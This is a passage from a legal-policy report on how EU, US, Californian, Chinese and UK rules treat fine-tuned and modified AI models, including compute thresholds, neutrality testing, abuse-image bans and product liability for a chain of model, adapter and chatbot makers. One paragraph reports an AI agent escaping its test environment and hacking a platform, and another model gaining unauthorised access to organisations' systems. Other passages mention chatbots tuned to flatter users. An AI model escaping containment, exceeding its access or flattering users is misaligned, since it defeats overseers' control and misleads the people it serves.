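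This is a clear improvement on compute alone, because it would catch the hate-speech model that the compute test would miss. But the company has to predict the model's behaviour from the data and the intended use, which is often impossible. Training a model on data that expresses a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos can make it misbehave broadly, and it is hard to imagine a scan that would have flagged that dataset before researchers tried it. The company doing the scan also has a financial reason to find nothing. Testing the model before and after tuning would be more reliable. Running a fixed set of questions, such as EMERGE, on both versions shouldn't be a heavy burden even for a small company, although no such set covers every kind of bad behaviour.

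Hacker and Holweg's test also measures risk rather than values. They would treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and increased only one, provided the reduced risks mattered most for the system's purpose. Perplexity's retuning of DeepSeek-R1 might well count as insubstantial because it replaced official positions with what Perplexity considered factual answers, even though it reversed the model's behaviour on about 300 political topics. A regulator who wanted to know whenever a company gave a model new values would need a different test from either of these.

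### Modifying a high-risk system

The Act is much stricter about changes to high-risk systems, and the amount of compute used doesn't matter. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system goes on the market that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include standards for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security.

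In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agency buys a system for ranking job applicants and trains an adapter for it on 20,000 of its own past decisions. The system shortlisted 30% of qualified women and 31% of qualified men before the tuning, and 22% and 34% afterwards. Its purpose hasn't changed, but the tuning has introduced bias from the agency's past decisions, which directly affects compliance with the requirements for data quality and accuracy. If the vendor didn't plan for this kind of tuning, the agency becomes the provider and has to show that the whole system complies. Under the general-purpose rules, the same adapter would be far too small to make the agency a provider.

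The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but Article 25 still requires it to cooperate and hand over the information the agency needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That exception hardly helps a vendor whose product was high-risk from the start, but it could mean that nobody is obliged to help a company that repurposes a general assistant.

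A company can repurpose a model without tuning it. Hacker and Holweg argue that if a human resources department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of even a few candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. Draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 complicates this. According to Mayer Brown, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The maker of a general assistant may therefore already be a high-risk provider unless it excludes such uses.

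Many tuned chatbots fall under neither set of rules. A company that tunes an open model into a flattering companion uses too little compute to become a model provider, and a companion chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system. The company still has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it needn't document how it gave the chatbot its character.

### Two Californian bills

California's legislature used fixed thresholds in SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties.

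For an original model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, California's compute threshold would have been close to the EU's one third. For one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have been 6% of the original compute, while the EU's would still be one third. California's rule would not have applied to Composer 2, because Kimi K2.5 was much too small to be a covered model.

SB 1047 differed more fundamentally in how it treated tuning below the threshold. It classed a lightly tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This made the original developer responsible for the worst dangers of small-scale tuning. The EU ensures that someone is responsible for them only when the model has systemic risk, and only indirectly. The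 drawback of SB 1047's approach is that a developer can't supervise what others do with parameters it has published. It can only test beforehand how easily someone could tune the model to cause harm, and decide not to release it if that would be too easy.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hacker and Holweg make much the same objection to measuring modifications by compute.

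SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, took effect in January 2026 and is mainly about transparency. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

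When the original developer tunes its own model, it may therefore have to publish a new report in California, whereas in the EU it updates an existing file. But California's law doesn't define "substantially modified". The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies, so each can choose its own test. A developer concerned with catastrophic risk might reasonably choose a test that making a chatbot more flattering would never meet. The law doesn't cover most downstream developers, because it applies only to those that use more than 10^26 FLOP themselves.

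### Postponed dates and first enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The dates in the table come from Mayer Brown and the European Commission.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
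| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied to new systems since August 2026. The amendments also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and providers had to comply by 2 December 2026.

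The recruitment agency therefore has another year before its adapter could make it a provider in practice. High-risk systems already in service by then will generally stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. A company could avoid the rules indefinitely by leaving an old system alone. Retuning the system to correct a bias might bring it under the rules, which gives companies a reason to put off useful improvements, though a minor retuning may not count as a significant change.

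The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). One set of requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

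The safety questions came after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

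None of these accounts mentions questions about downstream tuning. The AI Office could ask OpenAI or Anthropic how they tuned the agents, because Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request any information it needs to check whether a model's provider is complying. But a company that tuned an open model into a similar agent with less than a third of the original compute would normally not count as a provider, so the AI Office could not use Article 91 to ask for its reward model or preference data.

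## Laws that judge what a model has been tuned to say or make

The EU's compute threshold counts arithmetic operations regardless of what the training was for, so the Commission does not have to decide which values are acceptable. A regulator that reviewed the tuning stage would need a standard for good and bad values. A few governments have already written one. The United States has a standard for the political content of chatbots that its agencies buy, and China has one for chatbots offered to the public. The EU has banned image generators that make sexual abuse material, and the UK government has drafted a criminal offence with a similar aim. These rules differ in whether officials examine the tuning, the finished model or its output.

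### American purchasing rules

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, applies only to what federal agencies buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its reasoning that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies.

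In December 2025, the White House budget director sent agencies their instructions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally "encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

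The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap, because a model can pick up a political lean from ordinary instruction data, as Bhatia and colleagues' models did on immigration, without its developer intending it.

Vought divides what an agency can ask for into a compulsory minimum and an optional extra level.

| Disclosure | Compulsory? | What it could reveal about the tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs | Yes | Very little |
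| Model, system or data card | Yes | Perhaps a summary of the training |
| Training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters | No | What the developer was aiming for |
| Changes made to comply with another government's rules | No | Political tuning for a foreign market |
| Results and methods of bias tests | No | The tuning's effects, as the vendor measured them |
| Fine-tuning, prompts and filters added by a vendor that didn't develop the model | No | Whether a downstream developer changed the model, and how |

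An agency could learn a good deal about the tuning from the optional level, but neither level mentions preference data or reward models, and Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If the agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn also depends on how much the original developer will cooperate.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors assess themselves, that nobody has specified how detailed a model card must be, and that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her main example is Grok. In September 2025, three months before Vought's memo, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply it for $0.42 per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its "white genocide"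 claims among other outputs, but the administration kept expanding its use. A neutrality rule has little effect if the officials who enforce it can ignore violations by models they favour.

The Department of Energy went further than the memo required. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant function. A contractor that supplies a model based on another company's must, on request, report its fine-tuning and explain how it expects the changes to affect behaviour, bias or risk. It must also retest the system every year, give advance notice of material changes, and correct at its own expense any systematic bias the government identifies. The letter does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities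 run most of the department's laboratories.

This is one of the few rules anywhere that require a downstream developer to account for its tuning separately. It has no compute threshold, so it would cover Perplexity's tuning on 40,000 examples. The required explanation is only the tuning company's forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record, so the yearly tests are probably more useful. The clause is also stricter than Vought's memo in that it forbids default answers that favour a viewpoint even when the developer has disclosed the slant.

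The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has moved in the other direction. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to its summer draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend the model at any time.

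A contractor also has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less truthful, which is slow for a hosted chatbot. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have arrived when the episode was nearly over.

The GSA's clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a temporary departure from its ordinary regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

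### What a neutrality test measures

Vought and the Department of Energy suggest testing with prompt pairs, which are two requests that differ only in their political side. Suppose a tester writes 500 pairs, each asking for one speech supporting a policy and one opposing it. The model refuses only the left-wing speech in 10 pairs, only the right-wing speech in 40, and both in another 10. An even-handed model would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tests. The tester has found a bias in the finished model without seeing any of its tuning data.

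Factual questions are harder. If politicians of one party have made more false statements about a subject than their opponents have, a truthful model will correct that party more often and will look biased to anyone who only counts corrections. Retuning the model to correct both sides equally often would remove the apparent bias but make the model less truthful. In such cases the two American principles conflict, and somebody has to decide which statements were false.

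### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" rather than neutrality. Content that providers must not generate includes material that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity.

They also regulate tuning explicitly. Article 7 covers the data used for pretraining and for "optimisation training", the usual Chinese term for fine-tuning. Article 8 requires clear rules for data labellers, training for them, and spot checks on their work. When a service produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it and correct the fault by measures such as further training.

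In China, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The country's cybersecurity standards committee set out how to do the assessment in TC260-003, a technical document published in early 2024. It lists 31 risks, including eight that concern core socialist values and nine that concern discrimination. The provider tests its data and its model.

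| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

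The last test stops a developer from passing by training the model to refuse every sensitive question. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

Because the sample of 4,000 items comes from all the training data, the test covers a downstream developer's tuning closely but an original developer's hardly at all. If a laboratory pretrains a model on a billion documents and tunes it on a million examples, about four of the sampled items will be tuning examples. A company that only tunes somebody else's model has no pretraining data of its own, so its whole sample would come from the tuning set.

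Other parts of the document partly make up for this. The instructions for labellers must cover all 31 risks, and a second person must approve every item labelled for safety. During training, the developer must treat the safety of an answer as one of the main measures of its quality, which comes close to regulating what a reward model rewards. National standards that took effect in November 2025 develop these rules. One covers the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and another covers labelling.

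Applications built on a filed model can follow a lighter process and register with a provincial office. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and that 105 applications or functions had registered during that year. It described those registered as directly calling a filed model's capabilities, through a programming interface or by other means.

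A hospital chatbot that adds its own prompt and sends patients' questions to a filed model fits that description. A hospital that runs its own fine-tuned copy has changed the parameters and no longer calls the filed model, so on a plain reading it needs its own filing. The regulator's announcement doesn't specify how much tuning would require a separate filing, which leaves borderline cases to officials. TC260-003 also tells companies that build on another developer's foundation model to use a filed one, and tells providers to repeat their own security assessment after an important update.

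This regulatory design fits the technical evidence better than the EU's threshold does, because the company has to test the new combination however little compute it used. The problem is the standard used in the tests.

### Image generators built for abuse

The standard is far less disputed when the output is child sexual abuse material or a nonconsensual sexual image of a real person. Lawmakers have instead had to decide which object to prohibit.

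The EU added its ban to the list of forbidden practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, and it became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The recitals of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that providers may not market a system intended to make such material. They also may not market a general system for which this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless they have taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. People who use a system to make such material also break the ban, whatever safeguards the system has.

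For general systems, the recitals give data cleaning and refusal training as examples of adequate measures, along with measures outside the model such as prompt guardrails, content filters and misuse detection. Tuning is therefore one safeguard a provider can choose, and the authorities judge whether the whole set of safeguards demonstrably works. A developer may still give its model the general technical ability to generate or edit realistic images.

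The measures have to withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". Someone who retrains an open model to remove its refusals has presumably made such a modification, so the original developer would usually not be responsible for the result. Anyone who releases the retrained model for this purpose would be marketing a prohibited system of the first kind. When users bypass the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, though the recitals take into account that a developer cannot recall parameters it has openly released.

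The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of an image generator includes information in electronic form and covers things that only help someone make such images. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the House of Lords.

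The EU ban applies to AI systems, and an adapter generates nothing until someone combines it with a base model. A person who publishes only the adapter could therefore argue that they have not put a system on the market, and the recitals don't address this argument. The British rule is the only one discussed here that prohibits a piece of tuning in its own right, because under its wording the adapter file itself can be illegal if its maker adapted it for this use.

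Both laws rely on purpose partly because the usual alternative, testing the finished model, can be illegal. A tester who checks whether a generator will produce child abuse material may commit an offence if it does. The EU recitals allow for such testing where national law provides a defence, and in November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations do it.

### Thirty-five thousand adapters

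Adapters that depict real people were already common when these rules were being written. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants, many of them LoRA adapters, made to produce images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

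The count includes files that people could use to make harmless pictures, so it doesn't measure how many files break the new laws. The EU ban covers realistic intimate images made without consent, but a user could also make other kinds of images with an adapter that reproduces somebody's face.

Judging by these figures, a scheme for approving every adapter in advance would have to review dozens of new files a day in this one category, most of them from individuals rather than companies. By comparison, the FDA authorised 794 AI-enabled medical devices in three years. Rules for the platforms that host the files would cover fewer parties. Civitai, which hosted many of the adapters, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies.

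### Who sets the standard

Critics mainly object that reviewing values gives governments control over viewpoints. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued soon after Trump's order that it would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Civil liberties groups still have a milder version of this worry about the GSA's clause. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could declare some content ideological and refuse to deal with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though he sees less room for that than the earlier drafts allowed.

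EU lawmakers accepted that their ban interferes with free expression. They defended it as closely tailored because, for images of adults, it covers only realistic, intimate depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. Nobody can draw a similar boundary around "ideological content".

R1 1776, Perplexity's retuned version of DeepSeek-R1, shows how much the verdict depends on who is judging. Suppose both models took the Chinese test of 1,000 answers, 250 of the questions concerned subjects China censors, and the assessor accepted only evasions and official positions on those. In Perplexity's own tests, the original censored around 85% of its answers on such subjects and R1 1776 censored none. If both models did well on the other 750 questions, the original would pass with about 96% and R1 1776 would fail with 75%. An American agency applying the truth-seeking principle would probably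 prefer R1 1776, and could ask about changes made to the original to satisfy a foreign government. The 40,000 examples Perplexity used for retuning would count against the model in China and in its favor in the United States. The objection is therefore well founded wherever a government sets the standard.

Supporters of review reply that a reviewer can check a model against its developer's own published specification and leave the choice of values to the developer. The American neutrality principle already partly takes this approach, since it allows partisan judgements that users can readily discover. The executive order also told the budget office to let vendors meet that condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or the specification.

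The reply works fairly well for R1 1776. Perplexity said it wanted the model to give factual answers on subjects the original avoided, and a reviewer could confirm that the new model no longer avoids them. DeepSeek could publish a specification in which it promises that its model will follow official Chinese positions, and the original model would largely pass too. Customers would then know what each model was for and could choose between them. The method would also catch faults that matter to buyers whatever their politics. The compressed copy of Perplexity's smaller model would fail if a company sold it as uncensored, because the party-aligned refusals had returned. GPT-4o's flattering update would have failed against the Model Spec.

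But a promise to be "factual" brings back part of the problem. Historical evidence can settle whether Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but people who agree on all the facts about Taiwan's government and diplomatic relations still disagree about whether it is a country. A reviewer who marks either answer wrong is therefore taking a side. The reviewer could avoid this by testing only promises that are specific enough, such as one to describe both positions on Taiwan.

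Developers would soon notice that vague promises are safer. A company whose specification says only "be helpful and unbiased" can hardly violate it, while OpenAI and Anthropic could violate their long, detailed specifications in hundreds of ways. A regulator could respond by listing subjects that every specification must address. It would then be choosing which subjects are politically important. That is a much smaller power than choosing the answers, but a government could still abuse it.

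Checking a model against its own specification also does nothing about a developer whose declared values are bad. A companion chatbot openly designed to flatter its users would pass, and so would an image generator openly designed to make abuse material. Governments that adopt this kind of review for lawful political speech would still need outright prohibitions like the EU's for the image generator, and would have to decide separately whether the law should cover the chatbot.

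## Who pays when a customised model causes harm

A chatbot can follow its developer's published specification exactly and still injure someone. A court can then decide who pays without ruling on which values a model should have. Deciding who pays is harder when several companies built the chatbot.

Suppose company A releases a language model that anyone may download. Company B trains an adapter for it on pairs of answers in which judges preferred short, confident instructions, and publishes it. Company C combines the two in a chatbot that advises people doing their own home repairs. A customer asks how to replace a ceiling light. The chatbot tells him to turn off the wall switch but doesn't mention the main supply. The wire is still live, and he gets a shock and falls off his ladder. The accident costs him €300,000 in lost earnings and medical bills. In later tests, A's model fails to mention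 the main supply in 5% of such conversations, and C's chatbot in 15%.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. No court has yet applied the new rules. If C launched its chatbot on or before that date, the 1985 rules apply, though a later retuning could be large enough to make it a new product in law.

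Liability is strict, so the customer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive settles whether software is a product by expressly including it, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it in the cloud. But information is not a product, and C might argue that bad information hurt its customer. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim under the old rules. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The customer can reply, with good reason, that C's software composed the answer when he asked, and that the European Union recognises in the directive's recitals that software can cause damage through its execution. No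 court has decided which view is right for a chatbot.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. If C had sold investment advice and the customer had lost €300,000 by following it, he would have no claim under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability under the directive by themselves either.

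A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. C can't escape liability by printing "this is not professional advice" under every answer, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. C also can't escape liability because the chatbot's behaviour was unexpected, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. But courts have not agreed on what error rate makes a repair chatbot defective. A judge might compare it with an electrician, a printed manual or another chatbot, and might reach a different verdict depending on the comparison.

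### A claim against each company

The customer can sue any company that is liable for his injury and recover the whole €300,000 from it. The companies can then argue over who should bear the cost. The table shows how he would bring the claims under the Council of the EU (2024) text.

| Company | Why it could be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | It made a component, if its model was itself defective | The fault came from the adapter or from C's design |
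| B | It made a component, if the adapter was defective | It supplied the adapter free, outside any commercial activity, or the fault came from C's design |
| C | It made the chatbot and answers for the components it integrated | The chatbot was as safe as the public could expect |

C is the easiest party for the customer to claim against, because C is responsible for both the model and the adapter. The customer doesn't have to show which of them was at fault, so the legal question is much simpler than the technical one.

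B would probably fail if it objected that an adapter is only a file of numbers and that digital files as such are not products, because a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product. B has a better defence if C asked for short answers, because a component maker isn't liable for a defect that results from the product manufacturer's instructions.

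A's defence depends partly on when the defect appeared. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a software update or a substantial modification within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. C runs its chatbot on its own servers, so it can't escape liability by arguing that last week's retuning introduced the defect after launch.

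Whether A still controls a model that others have downloaded is less clear. A manufacturer has control over a modification if it authorises or consents to it. The European Union explains in the recitals that making integration possible, or not prohibiting it, doesn't amount to consent. An open licence goes further by expressly permitting modification. A court could read this as authorisation, which would make A liable for defects introduced by any downloader. It could also decide that A must consent to the particular modification. The second reading seems more sensible, but the question will stay uncertain until a court rules. If B had tuned the model through A's paid service, A would find it much harder to deny control.

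All three companies could also try the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Before researchers published their work on emergent misalignment in 2025, a company whose harmless-looking data made a model dangerous might have had a fair chance with this defence. It is much weaker now, even for a small company that has never heard of the research, because the test doesn't depend on what the company knew. It would hardly help with the ceiling light, since a few hundred test questions would have revealed the problem. Member states can also restrict the defence for particular types of product.

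### If the adapter was free

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If B is a hobbyist who uploaded the adapter to a public repository, the customer can't sue B under the directive. C alone is then liable for the adapter, because C built it into a commercial product.

Software comes back under the rules if the supplier charges for it. The same applies if the supplier requires users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A's position is less clear. It gives the model away, but it may do so to attract customers to its cloud service, and supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity. Its licence may also forbid some uses, in which case the model may not count as free and open-source software. Courts will have to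 decide both questions, and their decisions will affect many of the companies that release open models.

### Getting the evidence

Once the customer has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company he is suing to disclose relevant evidence. That could include B's preference pairs, its test results and the instructions it gave to the judges of those pairs. The court can also require the company to compile new documents or to present complicated material clearly. The court must keep its order proportionate and can restrict who sees trade secrets.

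Regulators would want much the same material in a separate review, but they would see it before anyone was hurt. The disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the customer sues only C, C may never have seen B's data. The directive leaves the rules on evidence from third parties to national law, so the customer may have to sue B as well to find out how B trained the adapter.

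A court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of damage. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Another presumption, the most important one for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The customer then only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. In the tests, the chatbot leaves out the main supply 15 times in 100 such conversations, compared with 5 times for A's model alone. If the adapter corrected none of the original failures, it is responsible for 10 of the 15, so there is a 67% chance that it caused this one. In a claim against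 B, that might well fall short where national law requires a high degree of probability, but it should be enough to count as "likely".

The customer still has to produce enough evidence to make his case likely, so Hacker and Holweg overstate it when they call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. The EU's recital describes the aim as helping claimants while avoiding a reversal.

### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

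Under a separate rule in the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The rule adds little to the claim against C, which is already the chatbot's manufacturer. It would matter if another company, D, bought C's chatbot, retuned it and sold it under C's name.

D would escape liability if it proved that the defect related to a part of the product that its modification hadn't affected. The defence is easy to apply to a van with a new refrigeration unit and faulty original brakes. In a neural network, even a small adapter can influence every answer, so D would struggle to identify an unaffected part. Running the old and new versions side by side would give a court better evidence than trying to divide the network into parts.

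Whether a modification is "substantial" depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions to be substantial. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act's threshold for when modifying a model makes a company a provider to also decide when it makes the company a manufacturer under the directive. They argue that the Act's definition should take precedence over the EU's general rules on consumer product safety where both apply, because the Act is more specific. Under what they describe as a one-to-one mapping, a company that became a provider by modifying a model would automatically count as a manufacturer if it also met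 the directive's other conditions.

The proposal is harder to defend when a modification takes little compute. Suppose D retunes the model in C's chatbot on 20,000 examples, and the share of answers that leave out the main supply rises from 15% to 40%. The training uses far less than the Commission's threshold of one third of the original compute, so D doesn't become the model's provider. If the proposal also meant that only providers could become manufacturers, D wouldn't become a manufacturer either, even though it had made the chatbot much more dangerous.

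Hacker and Holweg avoid this result because their test for who becomes a provider also depends on the likely consequences, and they generally class preference training as substantial. They also accept that a company might be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider. Their mapping is therefore safest when used only to infer that a provider is also a manufacturer. If courts also inferred that a company that isn't a provider isn't a manufacturer, and used the Commission's guidelines to decide who is a provider, a threshold meant to spare small companies paperwork would also prevent injured people from suing those companies as manufacturers.

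A court has good reason not to do this, because the Commission's guidelines don't bind it and the Act's formal definition of a substantial modification presupposes a conformity assessment, which a home repair chatbot doesn't normally need. The court could therefore conclude that the Act sets no threshold for this product and apply the directive's own test. Under that test, the higher risk would count against D.

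### Claims based on fault

The customer can also sue under national tort law, but usually has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Tort law covers some harms that the directive leaves out, such as defamation. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it knew about them and didn't act. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to companies that fine-tune language models, and to look to the AI Act when deciding how much care a company should have taken.

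Proving fault is difficult when three companies each hold part of the evidence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have reduced what claimants had to prove, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree.

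In October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI companies with the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted liability to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the Act requires very little of companies like B and C.

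### American rules on altered products

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law and varies between states. Under a widely used formulation, a seller is strictly liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change. In a 1980 New York case, a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered design, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In 1998 the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of such changes. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case that was less favourable to manufacturers, because the court accepted that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a defect.

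Suppose A had trained its model to warn about the main supply whenever someone asked about wiring, and B's adapter suppressed the warning. Under the New York approach, A could compare the adapter to the hole in the safety gate. The customer could reply that A released the model for people to modify, so modification was part of its intended use. He might also argue that A should have warned developers that further tuning can weaken safety behaviour.

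He has two more arguments under the rules for component suppliers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a supplier is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into a product and the integration created a defect in the product that caused the harm.

A would therefore face less risk of liability if it published the model and had no further contact with C than if its engineers helped C build the chatbot. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it may discourage A from giving help that would make the chatbot safer.

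### Google and Character.AI

A lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024, tested the second component argument. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI. She also sued its founders and Google, where they had worked before starting the company.

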